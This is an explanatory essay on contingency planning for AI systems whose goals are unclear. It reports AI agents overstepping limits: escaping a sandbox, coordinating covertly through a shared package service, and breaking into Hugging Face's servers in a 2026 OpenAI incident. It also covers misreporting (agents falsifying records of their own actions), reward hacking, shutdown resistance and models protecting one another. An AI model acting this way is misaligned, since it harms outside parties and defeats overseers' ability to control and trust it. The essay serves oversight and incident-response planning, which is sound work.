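# Contingency planning for AI systems whose goals are not understood

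## What it means not to understand a system's goals

Contingency planning for AI systems means deciding in advance what a developer will do if a system acts unexpectedly. Operators of aircraft, reactors and computer networks have long planned this way, but they usually know how their machines work because engineers wrote down the rules. The developer of a large AI model knows less about how it works. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which an automatic procedure adjusts until the model performs well. No one writes a goal into the weights or can yet confidently identify one by examining them.

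A system's goal here means the outcome that best predicts its behaviour across situations, including situations absent from its training. This definition does not depend on whether the system is conscious. A developer who can predict a system's behaviour in some tested conditions, but does not know what it will pursue in others, only partly understands it. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) consider it infeasible to understand such systems as thoroughly as safety engineers normally demand, because developers arrive at the behaviour by experiment on a large but limited set of examples. This lack of understanding is most serious for agents, which are models with tools such as a command line or a browser and permission to take many steps by themselves.

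### How training leaves the goal open

Most current language models first learn to predict text and then go through reinforcement learning. The developer sets a task, the model attempts it several times, and a grader, usually another program, gives each attempt a score, or reward. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. This process repeats many thousands of times with other tasks, and the developer's intention affects the weight adjustments only through the scores.

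For programming tasks, the score often comes from a test. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how Alibaba's model developers build such tasks. They take a repair that programmers once made to a public software project, separate it from its accompanying tests, and restore the project to its broken state. The model has to repair the project, and a script runs the tests and returns a single pass or fail result, which is the reward. The Qwen Team stresses that any such checker is a proxy for what people want.

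Suppose a developer trains an agent on 1,000 such tasks, and suppose the tests are sound on every one, so that only a correct repair passes. One possible agent has learned to solve the problem. Another has learned to satisfy the checker. Both submit correct repairs and both earn full marks 1,000 times, so the training procedure does not favour either. They come apart only on tasks of a sort that the training did not include:

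| Task | Agent that has learned to solve the problem | Agent that has learned to satisfy the checker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000: the tests are sound | Correct repair, pass | Correct repair, pass |
| 1,001: the tests overlook a defect | Repairs the defect, pass | May leave the defect, pass |
| 1,002: no correct repair can pass | Reports the problem, fail | Looks for some other way to a pass |

Researchers have built collections of coding tasks that no legitimate solution can pass. *Truthgate* (2026) reports that frontier models often pass them.

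*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the problem mathematically. Let U be the objective that the developer trains on and V some other objective. A training environment is ambiguous between U and V if, under every training distribution, exactly the same policies (rules for choosing actions) are optimal for both. If V also diverges badly from U under some other distribution, a training method that does not distinguish among agents that perform perfectly in training may produce one that pursues V when conditions change. The paper proves a stronger theorem for systems that learn to answer questions from a grader's feedback. If the grader makes mistakes during training, and an agent can learn to predict them, then every fully capable agent will reproduce the grader's verdicts, including the mistakes. If the grader makes mistakes only outside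 training, the same outcome is possible but not certain.

The theorems assume an agent that acts optimally under every change of conditions, which no real system does. The first theorem also assumes a training method that doesn't favor one goal over another. Real methods probably do favor some goals, though nobody can reliably say which, and the proof gives no probabilities.

Experiments show that AI systems sometimes learn the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that keep their skills in new conditions but use them to pursue the wrong goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) retells a well-known case in which an agent in a video game received a reward if and only if it collected a coin. The coin usually lay at the end of the level. When researchers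 moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the end of the level, even though the reward had been correct throughout.

Something similar to the coin game result shows up in language models. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model, which are copies of its weights saved during training. They trained two copies of the same checkpoint on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the preferences were reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the grader supposedly rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when it supposedly rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint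 the figures were 40% and 24%, so the dependence on the grader had grown during training. These checkpoints came from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training, and the figures do not describe the finished product.

### Three readings of a surprising act

Suppose an agent does something alarming, such as continuing to work after an instruction to shut down. A developer can interpret this in three ways.

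An agent may behave oddly because its task left it no sensible option. Instructions can be ambiguous, contradict each other or ask for the impossible. In its own pool of training tasks, the Qwen Team found instructions of a few words with no usable context, and tests that required a typing error as the correct output. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examines a test environment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had seemed to resist shutdown. The resistance disappeared once the researchers added to the prompt that complying with shutdown took priority.

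Researchers still disagree about how far wording explains such behaviour in general. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports that thirteen models differed widely in how often they resisted and were sensitive to how clear the instruction was. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) quotes a researcher whose team saw models protect one another from shutdown even though the prompts did not stress finishing the task. In a large study, the UK government's AI Security Institute varied both the clarity of instructions and the incentives to misbehave, and found that they had comparable influence. Wording therefore explains a good deal of the behaviour, but developers cannot assume that it explains all of it.

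The act may instead come from a learned habit, a pattern that training happened to reward and that now appears where nobody wants it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a harmless example, in which several versions of ChatGPT mentioned goblins and gremlins far too often. OpenAI had used a reward model to give its system a "Nerdy" persona, and it happened to score outputs with such creatures higher. Developers worry more about reward hacking, which is earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. After the Qwen Team filtered out faulty tasks and began to monitor behaviour during training, the rate at which its coding model passed tasks by hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the rate of legitimate passes rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. Such a habit can also spread beyond the tasks in which it was learned. Højmark and colleagues tested a version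 of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to reward-hack, and its behaviour shifted toward the grader's supposed preferences by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

On the most serious reading, the system has a stable aim that conflicts with the developer's. It pursues some outcome across many situations, and correction by the developer is an obstacle to that outcome. Anthropic (2026), reporting on simulations that looked for such failures, distinguishes this from harmful compliance, in which a model carries out a user's harmful request. A conflicting aim could be hard to detect. Højmark and colleagues point out that a system might seek the grader's approval only as a means, for instance to avoid modification, and would then have no reason to keep behaving well once the grader could no longer affect it.

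More than one explanation can be true of the same run. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, many of those that began by cheating had been given impossible tasks by accident, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A system may also have been pursuing no particular goal. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of a model's error is systematic and how much is incoherent. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) includes "pure malfunctions", which involve no misalignment, among the events that could trigger a loss of control. For planning purposes, an incoherent failure belongs with the faults because the system will not work around the repair, though the failure may do as much damage as a conflicting aim.

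That difference largely determines how much work a repair takes. A developer can fix a faulty task by rewriting the instructions or the test. To fix a habit, the developer has to change the reward and probably retrain the system from a point before the habit formed. Even these repairs may not be enough for a conflicting aim, because further training of the same kind could teach the system what the developer checks without changing the aim. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, similarly argues that a simple filter may be enough for an innocent error, but that a model that was deliberately subverting a rule will get round it, so the developer then needs sturdier and more expensive measures.

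When an AI system does something concerning, its developer seldom knows at first whether the system was pursuing a harmful aim or was confused or given a faulty task. *Model Incrimination*, a paper on investigating such cases, starts from the premise that the act alone is not enough to tell, since confusion can also produce it. METR estimates that a full investigation of an incident's root causes could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. An agent left running would take many steps in that time. The first response is therefore to stop the run and keep the evidence, whatever the cause, and then investigate. This loses some time and computing if the task turns out to have been faulty, but if the aim is real, it prevents further harm and, in a training run, stops rewarding the behaviour.

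### What counts as evidence about goals

Investigators can look for evidence of a system's goals in its behaviour, the reasoning it writes out before acting, and its internal workings. Behaviour is the easiest evidence to collect, but it cannot distinguish between two goals that lead to the same behaviour in every condition tested, and a system that detects a test may behave differently during it.

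A model's written reasoning can be frank, but the model may also act on something it never writes down. On evaluations designed to bring out grader-seeking, the o3 checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%.

Measurements of internal activity can catch some of what the text leaves out. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of this kind picked up signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading. But such tools may miss a goal that has no recognisable signature inside the network. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), researchers trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and a classifier that examined the networks could not learn to tell which task each had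 learned. Those networks were far simpler than a language model, so the result is suggestive at most. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence of the tools' limits. When AI agents tried to predict how changes to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour, those with tools for reading the model's internal activity did no better than those that only read the transcript.

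### The stages of a plan

People proposed ways to limit a system of unknown motives well before such systems existed. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the possible safeguards into motivation selection, which tries to give a system acceptable goals, and capability control, which limits what it can do whatever its goals are. Capability control includes boxing, which lets the system affect the world only through approved channels, and tripwires, which shut it down at signs of danger. It also includes incentives and deliberate limits on the system's abilities. Contingency planning relies on capability control because the plans have to work when motivation selection has failed or when nobody can tell whether it succeeded. Bloomfield and Rushby reach a similar position from ordinary safety engineering. They would place as little trust as possible in the AI component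 and guard it with simpler systems.

A contingency plan is a written decision, which the developer makes before an incident, about which signals call for which actions and who may take them. Its stages run in this order:

1. Prepare. The developer writes the plan and gives named people the authority to act on it.
2. Contain. Containment covers all the measures that limit what a system can reach or change, whatever it is trying to do. One part of it is the sandbox, an isolated computing environment in which a run takes place. Another is what Apollo Research calls permissions, which the developer should cut to the minimum that the task needs.
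3. Detect. A tripwire is a signal, chosen in advance, whose appearance triggers a set response. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists seven warning indicators, among them deception and the unauthorised acquisition of resources. An indicator becomes a tripwire only when somebody has attached a response to it.
4. Stop. The people with authority halt the run, and any others that might share the problem.
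5. Preserve. Staff save the records and put the weights in quarantine, which means restricted storage where the model is neither running nor deleted.
6. Investigate. Researchers try to establish whether a faulty task, a habit or a conflicting aim lay behind the act.
7. Decide. Someone with the authority to do so weighs the findings, including what is still unknown.
8. Resume or abandon. The developer may go on under tighter limits, give the system up, or choose a rollback, a return to an earlier checkpoint or product version that it believes to be free of the problem.

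In Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, the stop is an attempt to turn an error into a safe failure, as when a faulty train halts and the operator takes it out of service. They caution that recovery suits situations in which some failures are acceptable, and that it cannot be the main defence where the harm would be irreversible. For a system that could do irreversible harm, most of the protection has to come from the first three stages, and the developer has to treat near misses as reasons to stop.

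## A case from 2026: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can attack flawed software. To measure the models' full ability, it had switched off the filters that block such work in its public products. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on public sale, and a research model of similar size that OpenAI did not intend to release. The research model did most of the damage. The agents got out of the sandbox by using flaws in a shared software-package service.

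The technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026 is the main account of what its staff saw and did. Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the weeks after the attack that their own models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), but the public record of the OpenAI case is unusually detailed. OpenAI's staff had several chances to intervene before the agents reached Hugging Face, and the fair way to judge each one is by what the staff knew at the time.

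### Late May: a sighting during training

The behaviour first appeared in training. On 8 May OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent with no internet access a spreadsheet task that depended on online files. The agent tried to get out through the package service and failed, but left a file there in the process. Four days later another agent, which also lacked a file it needed, left a note on the service asking other agents to upload it. More agents found the note and added their own. The service became a message board for agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart. They could use it without breaking in because OpenAI had given them all the same login. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet.

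Around that date, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and saw instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not say what the team did next, but its training work continued. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the start of training for a new, "highly persistent" model to 11 June, based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. OpenAI confirms that the research model behind the attack trained while the message board and the internet access existed.

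The team had seen two warning signs that it could recognise without a theory about the agents' goals: supposedly isolated agents were exchanging messages, and agents without permission were online. A plan could have made either one a tripwire, even though a stray note on an internal server looks minor and, as far as is known, the team had no evidence of harm to anyone. The plan could have required the team to tell a named person the same day and to pause every training run that used the service until someone closed the route. This would have delayed research models that no customers were waiting for. Waiting also had a downside, since OpenAI later found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply during one of the runs that produced the research model.

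Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the attack to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to a New York Times investigation carried in DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*. The executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The reporters saw the messages, but the employees remain anonymous. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company takes such concerns seriously. If the account is right, OpenAI was deciding how to monitor its models under a release deadline, which is a good reason to make such decisions before a deadline is set.

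### 27 June: an alert and a decision to continue

On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the package service. OpenAI did not know this yet. The next day a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep in the research network, meaning that a program was trying many connection points to see which would respond. Responders traced the activity to the ExploitGym run and worked out that agents were using the package service as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

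Nobody outside OpenAI can say why. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the company's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. Responders may have taken scanning and intrusion as signs that the test was working, since agents in ExploitGym are supposed to attack software. If so, a general instruction to watch for suspicious behaviour would not have helped, because the evaluation required such behaviour.

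A more useful rule would have allowed the agent to attack only the program assigned by its task, and ended the run if it acted against any other system. On 27 June the responders already had the facts to apply such a rule, without having to decide how serious the activity was or what the agents were after. A plan could also have let the on-call staff stop a run on their own authority but required a senior colleague's approval to continue it after an alert of this kind. An evaluation is easy to restart, so a false alarm would have wasted some computing and perhaps a few days. Instead, the agents kept their administrator access for eight more days.

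### 5 to 8 July: the repair and the restart

Late on 4 July, heavy agent activity knocked out the package service. While restoring it the next day, responders found an unauthorised administrator account and added software that could run commands. They now knew that agents had taken control of a service shared by much of the research environment. They opened a security incident, took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. By 01:16 UTC on 6 July, a rebuilt service was running without the shared login and with the known weak points blocked. OpenAI reported the flaw to the service's developer the same day.

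Much of the response was sound. The responders moved quickly, kept the evidence and warned the supplier. However, their repair addressed how the agents got in, not why they had spent more than a week exploiting an internal service. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders of the response did not know about the message board or see the significance of the agents' communication. Yet one team had seen the board in use in late May, and the responders of 27 June had described it correctly. Apparently neither observation reached the people in charge on 5 July.

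Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. METR reports that researchers launched at least tens of thousands of agents in parallel, many of which ran for several days. The first runs in METR's data began at about 21:00 UTC, and by 00:06 UTC on 8 July agents were on the internet again through a previously unknown flaw. OpenAI used monitors on many training runs to check models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these evaluations.

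A plan could have set conditions for the restart, even though it could not have listed the new flaw in advance. The responders knew enough on 6 July to meet those conditions. Someone would have had to collect every earlier alert about the service and explain the agents' behaviour as well as the software fault. Testers would have had to attack the rebuilt service before agents could use it. The first batch could then have been small, with short runs and a person watching for outside connections. The agents in a small batch might not have found the flaw. If they had, only a handful would have escaped, and someone would already have been watching them.

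### 8 to 19 July: a breach that OpenAI did not see

Agents set up a new message board on 8 July. About 1,200 agents eventually used it, by METR's count, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. On 10 July an agent found and shared 14 working Hugging Face credentials that their owners had accidentally exposed online. On 11 July agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours they went from controlling a single process to having administrator access across several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 servers in all and copied four private code repositories. METR concludes that they were mainly looking for clues about how the benchmark's scorer worked.

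OpenAI made no decisions about the attack during these days because it did not know about it. Chance seems to have slowed the attack when a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same time, at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. METR could not establish why, but suspects that some outside process ended their runs before their budgets ran out. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

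Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI-driven attack had compromised its systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, asking whether the attacker had reached any of OpenAI's data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, lists among the main findings that OpenAI went a week without knowing what its agents had done.

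The announcement did not point to OpenAI, so the staff had no specific reason to suspect their own agents. They did know that OpenAI was running large cyber evaluations and that agents had seized an internal service less than two weeks earlier. A plan could have required staff to respond whenever another organisation reported an attack by AI agents, by searching OpenAI's outbound connections for that organisation's addresses. The search might have found nothing, since the agents relayed much of their traffic through other services. But it would have taken little effort, and the evaluations were still running on 17 July. By then, agents had turned back to OpenAI's own infrastructure.

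### 19 to 29 July: stopping in stages

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool raised the alert that finally exposed the activity, after detecting unusual use of the package service's identities. Responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself, and gained administrator control of a research cluster. Agents running on a different research model did part of this, reusing material that earlier agents had left in the package service.

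At 12:03 the responders knew only that some accounts were behaving oddly, and OpenAI does not say when they connected the alert with ExploitGym. Until then, they could not have stopped the right runs. But a plan could have set a time limit. If nobody could explain an alert about a shared service within, say, an hour, every agent would lose access to that service until somebody could. This would have interrupted a lot of harmless work, but that would have been reasonable given what had happened to the same service two weeks earlier.

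OpenAI learned of its part in the Hugging Face breach almost by accident. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company and asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the breach, and that the name of an OpenAI server appeared in its evidence. OpenAI (2026) accepted responsibility on 21 July in its first public account. There it credited its security team with the discovery and did not mention the May sighting or the responses of 27 June and 5 July, which it made public only in August.

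The shutdown itself took ten days:

| Date | What OpenAI stopped or locked | What it had not yet dealt with |
|---|---|---|
| 19 July | Active ExploitGym runs, from 17:37 UTC | New launches of the evaluation |
| 20 July | All launches of ExploitGym; agents' access to the package service; at first, all outside connections from the research sandboxes | Other work with the research model and its relatives |
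| By 23 July | All reported workloads of the model family; access to its weights | Training and inference that OpenAI stopped two days later |
| 25 July | All training and inference related to the research model, and to models derived from it | One little-used checkpoint |
| 29 July | The overlooked checkpoint | Nothing further that OpenAI has reported |

The order of these steps is understandable. On 19 July OpenAI knew of a problem in one evaluation and stopped that evaluation. By the end of 20 July it knew that its agents had attacked another company, which raised the question of whether the same model should keep running anywhere else. OpenAI took until 23 July to report the model family shut down and until 25 July to stop all related training and inference. It does not explain how these last two steps fit together.

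The last entry shows how hard it is to find every copy of a model. On 28 July OpenAI announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted access to it. Another checkpoint from the same family was still in use until staff shut it down a day later. A plan could have required an up-to-date register of every checkpoint, the models derived from it and where each was running. One order could then have covered all of them on 20 July.

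### What hindsight adds

Later discoveries revealed warnings that nobody at OpenAI is known to have seen at the time. OpenAI's logs show that agents were writing files to the package service as early as 20 April. An independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, later found that agents had used two Hugging Face accounts to probe that company's servers on 13 May. He argues in a Reuters report, published in The Straits Times as *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, that catching this could have prevented the July attack. Researchers who looked at his evidence found no sign that the probing had succeeded, and OpenAI says it had already disclosed that day's event. These discoveries justify better detection, but they don't justify blaming the people who answered the alerts in June and July.

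Criticism of the decisions of May, 27 June and 7 July is based on facts that staff had at the time. Even so, an earlier stop would not necessarily have prevented the attack. OpenAI interrupted the evaluations on 5 July and repaired the flaw, but agents found another within hours of the restart. If the on-call staff had stopped the run on 27 June and made the same repair, the result would probably have been similar. A pause in May would have been more likely to change the outcome, because the research model would then have trained without the message board.

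OpenAI has conceded part of this. Its technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its summary, published the same day, says "should" instead of "could". OpenAI also admits to weaknesses in how staff escalated the signals. It has since rewritten its escalation rules, redesigned its isolation measures and paused some training.

OpenAI also says that its current monitors of written reasoning would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, since the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made this assessment itself, after using the incident to improve its monitoring for this sort of behaviour, so the result may overstate how well the new system works. An alert is also not enough by itself. One went off on 27 June, and the responders who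 investigated it let the run continue.

### The limits of the outside review

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs, including the written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. To check how complete the data was, they traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them. They concluded that the data covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The figures for how many agents took part are therefore fairly reliable.

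The researchers' account of what the agents were doing, and why, is less certain. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes), far more than three people could read. The researchers therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the researchers sometimes missed for a while, and METR could not rule out that the agents had been deceptive. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents being studied had also falsified part of the record of their own actions, though the cases METR found were only small tests.

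Under OpenAI's terms, the company could remove any non-public information, and the reviewers could quote no more than thirty extracts of the agents' reasoning verbatim. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from cases that METR marks. The reviewers accepted no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting and editing choices, but they stand by their findings.

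The most important restriction for contingency planning was the review's scope. OpenAI confined it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later, so the researchers mostly studied one week. The period excluded the May sighting and the shutdown. It included the responses of 27 June and 5 July, but the agreed questions were about the agents and did not cover the effectiveness of the safeguards or the quality of OpenAI's investigation and repairs. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. Almost everything known about the decisions of OpenAI's staff therefore comes from OpenAI.

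## Writing the plan before training begins

OpenAI's responders had to judge during an incident how serious each alert was, what to do about it and who needed to know. A developer can settle most of this before a training run starts, when a disagreement takes up only meeting time. The plan has to define severity levels, the action for each level, who may stop a run without asking permission, who may restart it, and who must be told about the event and by when.

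### Planned responses for released models

In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) developed this kind of plan for models that customers already use. They found very little public work on what a developer should do when a released model turns out to be dangerous, so they adapted methods from computer-security teams. Their process starts with preparation, then moves to monitoring, execution and follow-up. During preparation, the developer chooses what will trigger a response, decides who has authority to act, and arranges fallbacks for customers who would lose the service.

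The developer can then respond in steps. It can block particular users, limit how often people use the model, remove a capability, forbid certain uses or shut the model down. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a company raises the number of prompts that customers may send per hour, which makes autonomous agents practical for the first time. Journalists discover agents running a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The company can quickly restore the old limit for everyone except approved customers, such as emergency services, because it already has a list of those customers and a playbook for such cases.

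Some of these restrictions can take effect automatically. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this where a failure would spread quickly, or where the developer has promised to act at a certain threshold. They would keep manual triggers for problems that the monitors miss and for decisions that need thought. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) adds that the developer needs predefined thresholds and continuous logging for any of this to work.

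The scheme only suits models that the developer runs on machines it controls, since nobody can enforce such limits on a model whose weights anyone can download. It also concerns released models, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal evaluation. A plan for training and evaluation can have fewer steps between letting a run continue and stopping it, because no customers depend on an unreleased model.

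### Levels, actions and authority

The following specimen covers training and internal evaluation. The time limits are illustrative, and a developer would set its own.

| Level | What staff can observe | Action | Who may stop, and who may restart | Who must hear, and by when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Odd or dishonest behaviour within the limits of the task, such as a false claim to have run a test | Log it and let the run continue | Stop: anyone on call. Restart: the run's owner | Safety team, by the next working day |
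| 2 | An attempt to cross a limit, with no sign that it succeeded | Pause the run and keep its records | Stop: anyone on call. Restart: the run's owner and the safety lead | Safety and security staff on call, within 30 minutes |
| 3 | A run has crossed a limit, or agents that should be isolated have communicated | Stop every run in the same environment and cut off the affected service | Stop: anyone on call. Restart: the safety lead and the security lead | Executives and company lawyers, within 4 hours |
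| 4 | A run may have entered or altered other people's systems, or staff cannot account for a copy of the weights | Stop every run of the model and its relatives, and quarantine the weights | Stop: anyone on call. Restart: the chief executive, with a board committee's agreement | Executives at once, affected outsiders the same day, authorities as the law requires |

The plan also needs a rule for events that could belong to more than one level. When one occurs, staff pause the run immediately and have 30 minutes to rule out the higher level. If they cannot, the higher level applies. Anyone may raise the level, but only the safety lead may lower it.

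The levels depend on what staff can observe, not on the agent's goals. How to choose the signals is a separate question, but each signal needs a level before the run begins.

One person can stop a run, but it usually takes two to restart it. A mistaken stop loses some time and the developer can correct it the next day, whereas a mistaken restart may be impossible to correct. The owner of a run may also have a deadline to meet, so from level 3 upward the specimen leaves the owner out of the decision to restart. What the people making that decision should require before they agree is settled later in the process.

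Every person named in the plan needs a deputy. OpenAI's report describes its responders handling alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July 2026, which all fell on weekends. A plan that depends on reaching one senior manager may fail at such times.

### An ambiguous event

Suppose an agent is doing bookkeeping exercises in a training run and has no permission to use the internet. At 02:10 on a Sunday, a monitor reports that a program in the agent's sandbox has tried to contact an address outside the company. The log does not show whether it received a response. The agent may have been looking for an answer online, or the request may have come from a software library, since many of them check for updates automatically.

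The engineer on call knows that something tried to cross a limit, so this is at least level 2. She pauses the run at 02:15 without asking anyone. She cannot yet rule out level 3 or 4, and if she still can't by 02:40, she must stop every run of the model.

At 02:35 she finds a firewall record showing that the outside address did reply. The run has crossed a limit, which makes this level 3. The address belongs to a public download site, and the program only read a page there, so she can rule out level 4. She stops the other runs in the same environment and calls the safety and security leads. The executives and lawyers have to hear about the incident by 06:35.

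By noon the investigators establish that a software library sent the request and the agent had nothing to do with it. The alert was a false alarm about the agent's goals, but it correctly identified a gap in the sandbox that any agent there could have used. The two leads keep the runs stopped until staff have closed the gap, and approve a restart on Monday afternoon. The company has lost about a day and a half of training on those runs.

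If level 3 had required a deliberate escape, the engineer would have had to work out in the middle of the night whether the agent meant to escape. The library would have been a plausible reason to go back to bed, which would have left the opening available to every other agent.

### The default when nobody is sure

The plan's default determines what happens while staff are still unsure. OpenAI changed its default in August 2026. The monitors that check models' reasoning and actions now page staff around the clock for the most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary. If the safety, security and research teams cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Responders may end the experiment sooner. OpenAI is working on a system to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers the page.

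A rule could instead require proof of harm before a run is stopped. This sounds reasonable to people who have spent weeks preparing a run, and it resembles the 27 June decision to let the evaluation continue. The choice between the rules depends on how bad it would be to stop a harmless run compared with continuing a harmful one.

Let *p* be the probability that an alert is real, *S* the cost of stopping for nothing, and *H* the harm that a stop would prevent if the alert is real. Stopping has the lower expected cost when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*S*, or in other words when

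*p* > *S* / (*S* + *H*).

Suppose, for illustration, that a needless pause wastes $50,000 in computing and staff time, and a breach that the pause would have prevented costs $10 million. The developer should then stop if the probability *p* that the alert is real is above 50,000 / 10,050,000, or about 0.5%. Under a rule that requires proof of harm, the developer would wait until *p* is close to 100%, and so would continue the run across almost the whole range in which stopping would be cheaper. Nobody can measure *p* precisely when an alert arrives, but a rough estimate is enough when the breach would cost hundreds of times more than the pause.

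Proof of harm may also be somewhere the developer cannot access. In July 2026, OpenAI depended on the victim, Hugging Face, to supply that proof.

The costs of false alarms add up. If a developer receives 50 severe alerts a month and clears 40 of them within half an hour, the other ten pauses cost $500,000 a month at the prices above. That is still worth paying if the pauses prevent one such breach every 20 months. If they prevent only one every ten years, improving the alarms is the better remedy. The formula also leaves out the effect of frequent false alarms on staff, who may tire and start to dismiss alerts just before the half hour is up.

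The balance changes for a model on public sale, because *S* includes harm to customers. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a shutdown could break the applications built on a model and, in some industries, cost lives. A shutdown also gives customers a reason to move to a competitor, which makes a cautious company less willing to act. For a released model, the default within 30 minutes could therefore be a narrower restriction, such as removing the model's ability to act on its own, followed by a full shutdown if the problem continues.

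The term "false positive" in OpenAI's rule is ambiguous for hacking evaluations, where some attacks are part of the task. Under a tighter wording, an alert would be false only if the reported event did not happen or the task expressly allowed it. The rule also covers only alerts that OpenAI's system classes as most severe, so a real problem with a lower grade would not trigger its time limit.

OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors surface concerning activity, and the teams then have another 30 minutes to decide, so the full delay can reach an hour. That would have been soon enough to interrupt the attack on Hugging Face. An AI system that acts faster might leave no time for a human decision, and an automatic pause would then be safer.

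### What the companies have written down

OpenAI already had a general plan for AI safety incidents. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the plan covers reports from monitors, employees, users, regulators and the press. Staff decide whether an event qualifies as an incident, assign a severity and notify the appropriate teams. Response teams then contain the incident and look for its root cause. The public description does not give the severity levels or any time limits.

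In August, OpenAI announced that it was adding a protocol for misaligned behaviour to this plan. The protocol has four parts:

1. Severity triggers set out which behaviours staff must escalate and how they should respond at each level. OpenAI's examples are attempts to get round a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and getting past another company's security controls.
2. An escalation procedure governs how reports from automatic monitors and from employees reach the people who assess them.
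3. Response ownership identifies the teams that must take part, including security and safety staff.
4. Decision rights settle who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, impose containment, coordinate notice to affected outsiders and approve restoration.

These parts of the protocol address the right failures. The May sighting apparently never reached the leaders of the July response, which was a problem of escalation and ownership. The advice of 27 June was a problem of triggers and decision rights. But OpenAI describes most of the protocol as planned or unfinished, and does not name in its report the people who hold each decision right, so an outsider cannot predict how the protocol would handle an ambiguous event.

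OpenAI also plans to set thresholds for reinforcement learning that separate behaviour requiring immediate containment from behaviour it can correct during the run or before the next one. These thresholds are useful because stopping the run is only one possible response to bad behaviour. However, training continues to reward the behaviour while staff decide which threshold applies.

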